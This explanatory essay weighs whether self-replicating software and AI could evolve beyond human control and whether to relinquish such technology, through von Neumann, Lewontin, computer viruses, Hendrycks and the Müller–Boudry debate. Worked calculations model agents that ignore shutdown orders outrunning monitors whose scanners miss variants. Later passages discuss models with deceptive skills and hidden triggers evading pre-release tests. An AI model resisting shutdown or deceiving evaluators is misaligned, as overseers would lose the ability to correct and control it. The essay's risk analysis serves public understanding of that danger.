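# Can software evolve beyond human control, and should such technologies be given up?

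## What would it mean for software to evolve and to escape control?

Self-replicating software, such as a computer virus, is code that makes working copies of itself. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems to study them, have also written small self-copying programs and watched populations of them change over many generations. The best-known of these systems are Tierra and Avida. The theory dates from the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine like itself and asked whether a line of such machines could grow more complex.

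This work has led to two disputes, one about facts and one about policy. The first is over whether programs that copy and change themselves could evolve without human direction, perhaps until people could no longer stop them, or whether computers are too closed and software too fragile for that. The second is over whether people should give up technologies such as self-replicating machines, as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 for those he judged too dangerous. Others now make similar proposals for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

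### Replication, variation and selection

Replication here means making a working copy that can itself make copies. A photocopied page does not qualify, because it cannot copy anything. Heritable variation means differences between copies that they pass on to the copies they make. Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of their differences.

Suppose a program of 100 instructions does nothing except write a copy of itself, one instruction per step, into free space in a computer's memory. The computer runs all programs at the same speed and deletes some at random when space runs short. Copying occasionally goes wrong, and most errors yield a program that does not run. But one error leaves out 20 instructions that copying did not need. The shortened program takes only 80 steps to copy itself, and its copies are also short. It starts out among 1,000 programs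 of the original length, and the computer may well delete it early. If it survives, its line has time to double five times in every 400 steps while the originals have time to double four times, so the ratio of short programs to long ones doubles. The two kinds are about equal in number after 4,000 steps, and the short ones outnumber the long ones by roughly a thousand to one after 8,000.

Nobody wrote or wanted the short program. It would have spread at the same rate if the missing 20 instructions had been a routine that shut the program down at its owner's command. The effect disappears if any one of the ingredients is missing. If copying were perfect, there would be no variants to select among. If an error affected only a single run of the program and not its text, the offspring would be of the old kind. And if the short text took as long to copy as the long one, their proportions would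 change only by chance.

Biologists state the same conditions more generally. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do so. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. He did not require scarcity either. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

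Lewontin also described a laboratory case very similar to the imaginary program. Spiegelman and his colleagues placed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions these were copied faster and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant had an advantage only in certain surroundings. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, it doubled in 2.0 minutes while the original RNA took 4.1, but without the substance both doubled every minute.

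### Breeding, natural selection and open-ended evolution

In artificial selection, people or a test they wrote pick which variants to copy. Dog breeders do this, and so does an engineer who generates a thousand candidate programs, scores them and keeps the best ten. Selection is natural when no one chooses and the variants that spread are those that survive and get copied in their environment, which can be inside a computer. The difference matters for control because breeders can end the process by no longer picking, and until they do, the variants get better at whatever the breeders measure. Under natural selection, variants get better at leaving copies, whatever else that involves.

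*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The boundary can blur. People run virus scanners to remove every virus, but the scanners remove only the viruses they recognise, which favours the ones they miss. Variation also need not be accidental. According to an account of the paper published by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, evolvable AI could pass on traits acquired in use and improve itself by design rather than wait for a lucky mutation.

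The shrinking program will stop shrinking once no shorter text can still copy itself, and the population will settle at that length. This is evolution in the ordinary sense. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of things and does not settle into a steady state. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) describe it loosely as the continual production of novel organisms, and note that some definitions also require complexity to rise. They found little agreement on anything more precise. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still reports no full consensus.

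Whether evolution is open-ended depends on what counts as "new". Alastair Channon, a speaker at the York workshop, gave the trivial example of an environment that favours longer strings of digits. If the strings can grow, new adaptive traits will appear without end, but hardly anyone would call the result open-ended in an interesting sense. Wolfgang Banzhaf, another speaker, suggested that novelty depends on the model an observer uses to describe the system. A shorter version of a known program is only a variation, because the existing model covers it. An innovation requires a change to the model, and an emergent novelty requires a change to the kinds of things any such model may contain. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses a definition from Banzhaf and his colleagues, under which an open-ended system must keep producing innovations and emergent novelties,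 not just variations.

Machine-learning researchers use a different test. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition that a system is open-ended if an outside observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Television static is always novel, but it fails because there is nothing in it to learn. A system could pass this test and fail Banzhaf's, so a claim that a program's evolution is open-ended means little unless we know which test it refers to.

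### Four claims that people run together

Talk of software "escaping" may refer to any of the following:

- Software copies itself without permission.
- The copies evolve.
- Their evolution has no limit.
- People can no longer stop them.

Stories of runaway machines tend to assert all of these together, as though each followed from the one before. None does.

Computer viruses normally copy themselves without authorisation but do not evolve. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), a study from an IBM laboratory, describes Michelangelo, a virus first found in New Zealand in early 1991. It spread between diskettes and hard disks, and if someone started an infected computer on 6 March of any year, it overwrote parts of the disk with random data. It did not need to change from copy to copy in order to spread. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) distinguishes "standard"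 self-replicators, which only make faithful copies, from "evolvable" ones, which can pass on differences and are therefore subject to natural selection.

Copies can also evolve for a while and then stop, as the shrinking program does. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) similarly observe in *Digital Genesis* that digital populations often show an early burst of interesting activity, after which nothing qualitatively new appears.

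Unlimited evolution would not by itself mean loss of control. Channon's program Geb, an artificial world of evolving organisms, counts as unbounded on a statistical measure of accumulated adaptive success. Some of the other speakers at York doubted such measures, and one objected that the researcher has to decide in advance what the evolving components are. But even if Geb's evolution is unbounded, Geb is a simulation, and whoever runs it can switch it off.

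Conversely, people can lose control of software that never evolves. White and colleagues called viruses a persistent problem on every popular microcomputer. A technician could clean any given machine, but nobody could clean all the world's diskettes at once. The phrase "can no longer stop them" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that people cannot delete a particular copy, or only that they cannot delete every copy. The second is a much weaker failure, and it happened long ago with computer viruses.

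Software can do harm even if none of the more dramatic claims are true. The Michelangelo virus could destroy data without evolving at all, although it did far less damage than the press had predicted, with forecasts of up to millions of wrecked systems. White and colleagues estimated that ordinary hardware faults would disable about as many disks that day. Tumours are a graver example from biology. Lewontin counted them as natural selection among cells, in which fast-dividing lines crowd out normal ones, and they can kill without an endless supply of novelty. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", meaning human-level intelligence. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an otherwise sceptical reply in Quillette, quotes the sentence with approval.

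### The condition for spread

A population of programs can grow only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone or something removes it. Let *b* be the average number of new copies that one copy makes per day, and *d* the chance per day that it disappears. A copy then lasts 1/*d* days on average and leaves *b*/*d* successors. The condition is

*b*/*d* > 1.

A program that copies itself every ten days and survives for twenty leaves two copies, so one copy becomes about a thousand after ten generations. If owners learn to find and remove it within eight days, it leaves an average of 0.8 copies, and a hundred copies fall to about eleven after ten generations.

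White and colleagues call *b* the birth rate, *d* the death rate, and the point at which they are equal the epidemic threshold. In their simulation of 100 machines, a virus with a birth rate 10 per cent below its death rate infected a few machines and vanished. Above the threshold, a virus may still die out early by bad luck. In the simplest model, a virus that starts from a single copy does so with probability *d*/*b*, so one that spreads five times as fast as people remove it fails one time in five. A virus that survives eventually levels off, because more and more of its contacts are with machines that already carry it. White and colleagues also found that where people share software mainly within small circles, the worldwide total may grow slowly, in almost a straight line. Of the thousands of viruses then known for the DOS operating system, fewer than 10 per cent had turned up in real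 incidents among the several hundred thousand computers that IBM monitored.

Both rates depend on the surroundings as much as on the program. The Brain virus, first observed in 1987, was stored on diskettes and became active when someone started a computer from one. Once most computers started from hard disks, Brain had few chances to copy itself and became rare without anyone having to find every copy. It appeared only once in IBM's sample after 1990.

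Evolution can make software harder to control. People can eliminate a population of identical copies by lowering the birth rate or raising the death rate until deaths exceed births, and then waiting. When copies vary, the same pressure may suppress most variants but miss one, which then multiplies.

### Von Neumann's automaton and the complexity threshold

The condition for spread concerns only numbers. Von Neumann asked whether machines could produce offspring more complicated than themselves. In a December 1949 lecture, which Arthur Burks published after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he began with two observations that seem to conflict. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, more complicated ones. But machine tools make things simpler than themselves, and apparently must, because a machine that builds another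 needs a complete description of it and the means to carry it out.

To resolve this he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of perhaps a dozen kinds: switches, rigid bars, contracting "muscles", devices that join and cut. The machine has these components:

- *A*, a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it.
- *B*, a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it.
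- *C*, a controller, which sets *B* and *A* to work in turn.
- φ(*A* + *B* + *C*), a coded description of the other three, on a chain of parts that works like punched tape.

First *C* has *B* copy the description until there are three. Then *A* builds a new *A* + *B* + *C*, using up one description. Finally *C* attaches one description to the new machine and releases it, while the parent keeps the last. There are now two complete machines. Neither the constructor nor the copier can reproduce itself alone. The design works because the machine uses the description in two ways, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy. As Taylor and Dorin point out, this avoids an infinite regress in which each description would have to contain a description of itself.

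Von Neumann then added another device *D*, which could be anything, to both the machine and its description, so that the machine makes a *D* along with each copy of itself. A random change in the working parts *A*, *B* or *C* will usually stop reproduction, but if the change is in the part of the description that specifies *D*, the machine still reproduces, and its offspring has an altered device *D*′ and passes it on. Von Neumann recognised the same pattern in biological mutation, where most random changes are lethal and a few are heritable.

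This gave him the idea of a threshold of complexity, below which a machine can make only simpler machines. Machines above it can make others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold would lie in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

Von Neumann acknowledged that this was loose. He had no definition of complexity, and he admitted that the answer depends on the choice of parts, since the problem disappears by definition if they are too large and elaborate. In a later manuscript he promised to prove that machines can construct and reproduce themselves, but he left open whether they would evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, because he thought the question was not yet clear enough to answer. He had shown that machines building more complex machines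 is logically possible, but not that variation and selection would lead to greater complexity. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) later proved that a threshold exists, though within its own theory, which measures each entity by a "generation rank".

His warning about parts applies fairly strongly to software. A program can copy itself with a few instructions, rather than millions of parts, because the computer already supplies the machinery that reads, writes and runs code. We can learn little from such easy copying about whether the copies can become more complex.

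### Relinquishment

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology or pursue certain knowledge because of the dangers. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only specified dangerous uses or designs while the wider field continues. A rule against programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers would be fine-grained, but ending all research on self-replicating software would be too broad to qualify.

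If software could never evolve by itself, there would be no reason to give it up for fear of what a harmless program's descendants might become. Unauthorised copying would still be an argument for relinquishment, since a virus does its damage without evolving. If software could evolve, there would still be alternatives to giving it up. According to HUN-REN, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete and centralised human control, which would restrict how people build AI without requiring them to abandon it. Taylor and Dorin report that designers of self-replicating factories usually regard evolution as a danger to prevent with safeguards. The choice between such measures and relinquishment depends on whether the safeguards would work, what people would lose by going without the technology, and whether those who gave it up could count on others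 to do the same. Experiments with evolving programs help answer only the first of these questions.

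## Why might evolving machines slip out of human control?

The English writer Samuel Butler raised this possibility in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In his essay "Darwin Among the Machines", he pointed to the beginnings of miniaturisation, self-reproduction and telecommunication among machines, predicted that people would lose control of their creations, and proposed destroying every machine. Dyson (1997), in a piece also titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, quotes Butler's later account of his reasoning. Butler had asked himself whether life might be only a very intricate mechanism. If so, he saw no reason why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living, and "we were certainly doing our best to make them so".

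That last remark raises a difficulty with the argument that has never been fully resolved. The machines of 1863 improved because engineers redesigned them and multiplied because factories built them, so if machines were evolving, people were selecting which ones survived.

Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would have designed new organisms, in computers or in living tissue, that would reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin wrote the paper for a symposium on where science would lead over that period. They thought economic incentives made this evolution unavoidable. One of their examples was a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and use it to build more of themselves. The study concluded that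 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start the process, after which the return on the first investment would be almost unlimited.

They did not claim that the computer viruses of 1990 evolved naturally. Random changes nearly always broke a virus, and new strains came from programmers. But they expected someone eventually to create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve. They estimated the brain's processing power at 10 billion neurons times 100 bits per second. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, so they expected computers to match the brain by about 2025. If their estimate of the brain's power was off by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only twenty years. They were much less confident about software, which would have to learn, write other programs and add to itself.

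Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to change rapidly because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. In Darwinian evolution, an animal passes on its genes but not the muscles it has built or the things it has learned. Lamarck believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. He was wrong about giraffes, but human culture does work this way, because people teach their children what they have learned. Farmer and Belin noted that culture had taken humanity to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. An artificial organism could improve its own design in a similar way, like a giraffe that sees that a longer neck would be useful and edits its offspring's genes. People would do the editing at first, much as car makers revise a blueprint, and the organisms might later do it themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026)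 calls evolution in AI "Lamarckian" when later models inherit learned improvements, and "agent-directed" when the AI system itself directs the search for improvements.

They called for action to shape these organisms before any appeared. In particular, they wanted treaties to suppress military uses in advance, because self-reproducing war machines might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to do so. Unlike Bill Joy ten years later, they did not want people to give the technology up. They wrote that to shun artificial life without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism", and that humanity's successors might be wiser than humanity. They did not explain how treaties would hold back weapons if economic and political pressures were as irresistible as they believed.

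### The argument as a series of premises

The best-known recent version comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates his case more briefly. Farmer and Belin's claim about speed fits naturally into it, as does a claim about imperfect control from the 2026 paper on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Put together, the argument is:

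1. AI systems vary, newer ones inherit traits from older ones, and some kinds spread more than others.
2. Competition decides which kinds spread, and no one who cares about keeping control does.
3. The kinds that spread under competition are those that gain influence at people's expense.
4. Overseers cannot remove such systems as fast as they multiply.
5. All this happens too quickly for people to correct their mistakes.
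6. Therefore people will lose control of AI systems.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

Hendrycks relies on the conditions Lewontin set out in 1970, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* asserts that they apply to AI. Developers do train models that differ from one another, build new ones with the methods and data of the old, and withdraw those that few people use. Some also publish a model's weights, the stored numbers that make it up, so anyone who has them can alter the model and pass it on. Müller and colleagues propose treating such model variants as genetic material.

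The premise is true but weak. Farmer and Belin pointed out that cars "evolve" in this sense, since manufacturers copy and modify the designs that sell, and nobody worries that cars will escape human control.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a more demanding test. They are concerned with agents, AI models connected to tools so that they can carry out a series of actions on a computer, and they ask whether such a system can "become a lineage". An assessor would look for five properties:

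- The system can create new instances of itself without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- It has some means of changing them, such as rewriting its own code or training further.
- Something rewards some variants over others, whether a test score, a market or mere survival.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or the like.

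Continual Harness is an experimental agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. It reportedly varies and keeps its changes, but one agent that keeps revising itself is not a lineage, because nothing has multiplied. The test is useful because it separates systems that satisfy Lewontin's conditions only with people's help from those that could satisfy them alone.

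### Who decides which variants to copy?

Hendrycks attributes the risk to competition. Suppose a company can make its model more capable by a method that also makes the model harder for its own staff to understand. If customers pay for capability, rivals must adopt the method or lose business, even though no one at any of the companies wanted a model that was harder to understand. On this view, the market selects among AI systems as climate and predators select among living things. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that the result will be an ecosystem of competing AI systems that people may struggle to keep under control.

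The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject the comparison. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), they argue that developers do not select blindly, as a natural environment does. An article from Human Progress illustrates the difference with dogs, which have evolved to suit their breeders because owners usually put down dogs that attack people, or at least do not breed from them. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it regains that freedom. House cats, most of which roam about, are only partly domesticated. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* finds this criterion in use among nineteenth-century societies for acclimatising plants and animals. By this standard, AI is thoroughly domesticated. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and customers all press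 for obedient and helpful systems, even to the point where the systems flatter their users.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction, with their breeder scenario corresponding to domestication and their ecosystem scenario to going feral. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they agree that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control. They disagree with Boudry about how secure that control is.

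One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests whether the new version does anything useful and interesting. They see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the tests are standard sets of programming problems chosen by the researchers, so people still decide which agents have offspring. He seems right about this case, since agents that alter themselves still cannot change what counts as success, and the researchers can switch the process off.

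Müller and colleagues have a better case when a model's weights are published. They argue that when a model is easy to copy and modify, "many selectors (users, hobbyists, competitors) shape fitness". A company may select for docility, while a platform that adopts its model selects for whatever keeps people clicking and a criminal selects for skill at attack. Traits that the company bred out can then return. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless medieval farmers produced crop varieties with no central plan, and because their tastes differed, the varieties did not all converge on one type. When a criminal breeds a malicious model, the harm comes from human intentions.

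This is a good answer to the charge that selection is already blind, but a weaker one to the charge that control is slipping. A single breeder can end an undesirable line by no longer breeding from it, but when thousands of people hold copies of a model, none of them can end it alone, and some will not want to. For a regulator, a model that evades spam filters because spammers prefer such models is no easier to get rid of than one that nobody chose. Competition among developers does not make selection blind, contrary to what Hendrycks supposes, but human choice at every step does not guarantee that anyone controls the outcome.

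### A variant that resists control

A small calculation shows how much depends on who sets the conditions of survival. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of agents have a trait that makes them resist control, such as a tendency to ignore an order to shut down, and that these agents leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. At the start there is one resistant agent for every 99 ordinary ones. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after *n* generations it is

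1.1ⁿ / 99.

The resistant agents make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which requires 1.1ⁿ = 99, or *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

If overseers find and remove a fifth of the resistant agents in every generation before those agents can copy themselves, the multiplier falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The ratio halves about every five and a half generations, and after 48 generations only about one agent in 46,000 is resistant. In a population of 10,000, the trait has probably died out.

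More generally, if resistant agents leave 1 + *s* times as many copies as the rest and overseers remove a share *c* of them, the trait spreads only if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) > 1.

If a trait gives machines a 10 per cent advantage, overseers must catch just over one in eleven of the machines that carry it to stop it from spreading. If they catch one in twenty, the trait still spreads, but it takes about 104 generations to reach half the population instead of 48.

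The value of *s* for the same trait depends on what determines which agents are copied. If agents copy themselves from machine to machine, those that ignore shutdown orders run for longer and leave more copies, so *s* is positive. It is also positive if customers prefer agents that keep working through interruptions. If a developer makes all the copies and copies only agents that have passed a shutdown test, *s* is negative and the trait disappears without further policing. The time available depends on how long each generation lasts. If each generation is a new product released every three months, 48 generations take twelve years, but if the agents copy themselves daily, 48 generations take about seven weeks.

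### Do selfish systems win?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the word "selfish" for traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans, whatever the systems' motives. By this definition, an AI system behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because people then have less control over what happens inside those successors.

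Boudry objects that this use of the word is misleading when people do the breeding. It is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate their owners' taste for cute animals, when in fact people selected poodles for their fluffiness. Müller and colleagues are more willing to use such language, and ask who was controlling whom when growers bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its intoxicating ingredient. The disagreement is partly about wording, but Boudry's point exposes a gap in the argument. A system may spread because people want it, and they can often stop wanting it. Hendrycks's argument requires AI systems to have influence that people cannot take back, but the *Overview* says only that they "could" become embedded in society to that degree.

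Boudry also objects that trained systems have no history of fighting one another for survival. Animals are aggressive because their ancestors competed for food and mates, whereas developers train an AI system to satisfy customers. His example is chess computers, which programmers have selected for cognitive ability for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they have become no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance does not come with intelligence. Someone has to program it, or it has to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

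The chess example shows that skill does not automatically bring a wish to escape, but it is weaker evidence about agents. A chess program can only choose moves, so no variant could leave more copies by evading its owner. An agent with access to a browser and a company's computers has that opportunity, and the planning that makes it useful for ordinary work would also help it get around a restriction.

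Müller and colleagues make roughly this reply to the analogy with domestication. Farmers bred cows for milk and trees for fruit, and giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control animals. They write that this kind of selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control". In the calculation, a more capable agent may be worth more to its users, which raises *s*, and may also be better at hiding from overseers, which lowers *c*. If resistance came with abilities that doubled the number of copies, overseers would have to catch half of all resistant agents in each generation rather than one in eleven.

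The contrast with milk and fruit is a little too neat, because breeders have also selected for control, for example by culling aggressive dogs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, concedes that thousands of years of breeding have made domesticated species more controllable. Developers can likewise select for obedience alongside intelligence, and Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's claim that models have scored better on tests of alignment, meaning conformity to human aims, as competition has grown. But no breeder has had to control an animal more intelligent than a human. If developers must sometimes give up usefulness to gain control, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintain in *Reply to Boudry*, then past success with dogs is weak evidence of which they will choose.

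Müller and colleagues argue from biology that AI could be dangerous well short of human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates mammals that do. The HUN-REN Centre adds that people and AI systems share resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need. The Brighter Side of News, in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, reports another of the paper's examples, cyanobacteria, which poisoned much of the planet for earlier organisms simply by releasing oxygen. Nobody controls the reproduction of the organisms in these examples. They show that the ecosystem scenario could be dangerous even with fairly stupid systems, but they give no reason to think that a breeder's systems would turn out the same way.

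### Can overseers keep up?

The calculation above assumed that overseers catch the same share of resistant agents in every generation, but imperfect control, like a virus scanner, favours whatever it misses. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 resists shutdown and has a feature the overseers' scanner does not recognise. While the recognised kind shrinks by a factor of 0.88 per generation, this one keeps its full advantage of 10 per cent and makes up half the population after about 97 generations. Catching more of the recognised kind would make no difference, so the overseers have to notice the new kind and change the scanner.

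Testing before release has limits too. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge complicated systems by their behaviour without fully understanding how they work. Such tests tend to miss rare failures. For example, if an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

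Deception would make the tests even less reliable. Müller and colleagues say that ordinary safety procedures already leave some models with deceptive skills and hidden triggers, conditions under which a model's behaviour changes. Boudry thinks it premature to call this deception. He says that language models continue the kind of text they are given, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to out-reproduce honest ones over many generations, and at present laboratories retrain a model when they find it deceiving people. He is right that the behaviour is not evidence of natural selection. But retraining removes only the deception that a laboratory detects. If some goes undetected, repeated retraining could select for deception that is harder to detect, as an incomplete course of antibiotics can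 select for resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of the deception hardly matters, since a system that deceives people gains leverage over them and might use it to start replicating.

The speed at which software could evolve makes the overseers' position worse. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum describes the paper's suggestion that a language model could do something similar by working out which function it needs to survive and then finding code that provides it. Many agents could adopt the same code at once. If the unrecognised variant in the example began with 10 per cent of the population, it would reach half in 23 generations instead of 97. This is a more specific form of Farmer and Belin's Lamarckian speed-up. The argument is reasonable, but defenders also design their improvements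 and copy them from one another, so both sides would move quickly and the defenders would not necessarily lose.

Boudry expects an arms race between people and feral AI systems, without a final winner. He agrees that such systems would probably be very hard to eradicate, and notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But malware and antivirus software have competed for decades with no truly catastrophic result, even though some viruses alter their own code. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that human hunters wiped out several species of large animals, but those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have obedient AI systems to help them. Only a rogue system that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could win permanently, and he finds this very implausible.

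The comparison with parasites holds as long as AI systems depend on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, and a program that ruined the people who run its data centres would soon have nothing to run on. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues think AI systems still rely on humans for maintenance. This limit would not apply to a system that could maintain its own hardware. The record of malware is not fully reassuring either, since programmers made most of the changes in past viruses.

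There is still disagreement about how close any of this is. In the April paper, according to the same report, Müller and colleagues said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, but their July reply cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved, but argued that it opened the way to the ecosystem scenario. They had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry answered that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for an immensely long time, while AI has only ever been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood the comparison. They meant that the routes by which new animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have narrowed them.

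In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and he agrees that a ban on self-replicating agents in the wild is probably right. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This principle supports such a ban, but it gives less support to their larger demand for complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would presumably end the publication of model weights, and whether that is justified depends on how likely the disaster is.

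## Is a computer too closed a system for open-ended evolution?

Boudry and his critics disagree about who will control evolving software, but neither side doubts that software could go on evolving. Several theorists of biology have given reasons to doubt it. A computer looks like a closed system, one whose designer has fixed all the possible parts, states and rules in advance. The processor has a fixed set of instructions and the memory has a fixed number of cells, so anything that evolves inside seems to be only a rearrangement of what the designer put there. This is the basis for five separate arguments that evolution in a computer must eventually stop producing anything new, or must lack something that evolution in nature has.

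### New words but no new letters

Peter Cariani uses "primitive" to mean a basic element of a system that no combination of its other elements will produce. His *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (2009) distinguishes new combinations of existing primitives from the creation of new ones. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) compares primitives to the letters of an alphabet. A device can spell new words by recombining primitives, but to add letters it has to create new ones.

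Cariani sorts devices by how much of themselves they can change:

- A non-adaptive device has fixed sensors, fixed effectors (the parts that act on the world) and fixed wiring between them. Most production-line robots are like this.
- An adaptive computational device keeps the same sensors and effectors but changes the connections between them with experience. Anything that learns belongs here. One example is a Khepera, a small research robot, that learned to judge from an object's size whether it could pick the object up.
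- A structurally adaptive device builds new sensors, effectors or control mechanisms. Evolution did this when it produced colour vision, flight and the cerebral cortex.

The standard Khepera robot has sixteen infrared and light sensors with 1,024 possible readings each, giving about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations. However much it learns, it cannot detect sound with these sensors. Cariani (1998) concludes more generally that a device's sensors determine which distinctions it can make. A program in a simulated world can sense only what its programmer chose to simulate and act only through the processor's existing instructions. Evolution can recombine these primitives but cannot add to them. If open-ended evolution requires new primitives, such a program is incapable of it.

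Two physical devices show what Cariani thinks is missing. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Iron threads grew where the current was strongest. Because the threads conducted better than the liquid, they drew more current and kept growing, while unused threads dissolved. Pask rewarded the dish with extra current whenever it responded as he wished, which let the threads grow more without specifying their shape. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetism all affected their growth, so any of these could become an input. In about half a day, without supplying a microphone, he trained the threads to detect sound and tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

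The other device arose by accident, when Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual capacitors. He built a board on which about 1,500 electronic switches could connect transistors in different ways. A program on an ordinary computer set the switches, measured the output and bred from the best settings. At first nothing oscillated, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of his twenty runs then produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals that the board's metal tracks, acting as an aerial, picked up from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals happened to be steady enough during the two milliseconds of each measurement. Bird and colleagues count this as only the second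 experimental system to have constructed a new sensor, after Pask's.

The radio supports Cariani's distinction, but it also shows that the argument against open-ended evolution in computers applies only to software confined to a simulation. The program that bred the circuits was an ordinary evolutionary program with a fixed list of instructions. It found a new sensor because each trial took place in real hardware, which had properties that nobody had specified. If Layzell had tested the same circuits in a simulator without radio waves, the program could not have found that sensor.

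A fixed alphabet does not prevent open-ended evolution either. Genes have used the same four chemical letters for billions of years, and eyes still evolved. They could evolve because the proteins those letters specify act in a physical world where light exists. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) similarly traces the stronger kinds of open-endedness to the building blocks of organisms and the laws of their environment.

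Bird and colleagues consider it undecided whether a program can make new primitives without help from the physical world. Cariani suggests that groups of neurons might act as internal sensors and so generate new types of signal, in effect new concepts, without changes to the eyes or ears. If brains do this, perhaps a program could too, by building new detectors for patterns in its own data. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* reports that Stringmol, an artificial-life system of self-copying programs, has produced both kinds of novelty that Banzhaf's definition requires. But that definition measures changes in the model an observer needs to describe the system. Cariani could accept the result and still deny that any program in Stringmol had sensed something outside its simulation, so the result does not refute his claim about sealed simulations.

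### Symbols and the machinery that reads them

Howard Pattee, a theorist of biological organisation, studied how organisms read their own descriptions. Rocha (2000), in *Syntactic Autonomy*, explains Pattee's view using von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. To copy itself without a description, an enzyme would have to unfold so that something could inspect its inner parts, which gets harder as the molecule gets more complicated. Cells avoid this problem by storing descriptions in DNA, which does very little. Almost all DNA sequences are equally stable, so a sequence can stand for a protein without behaving like one.

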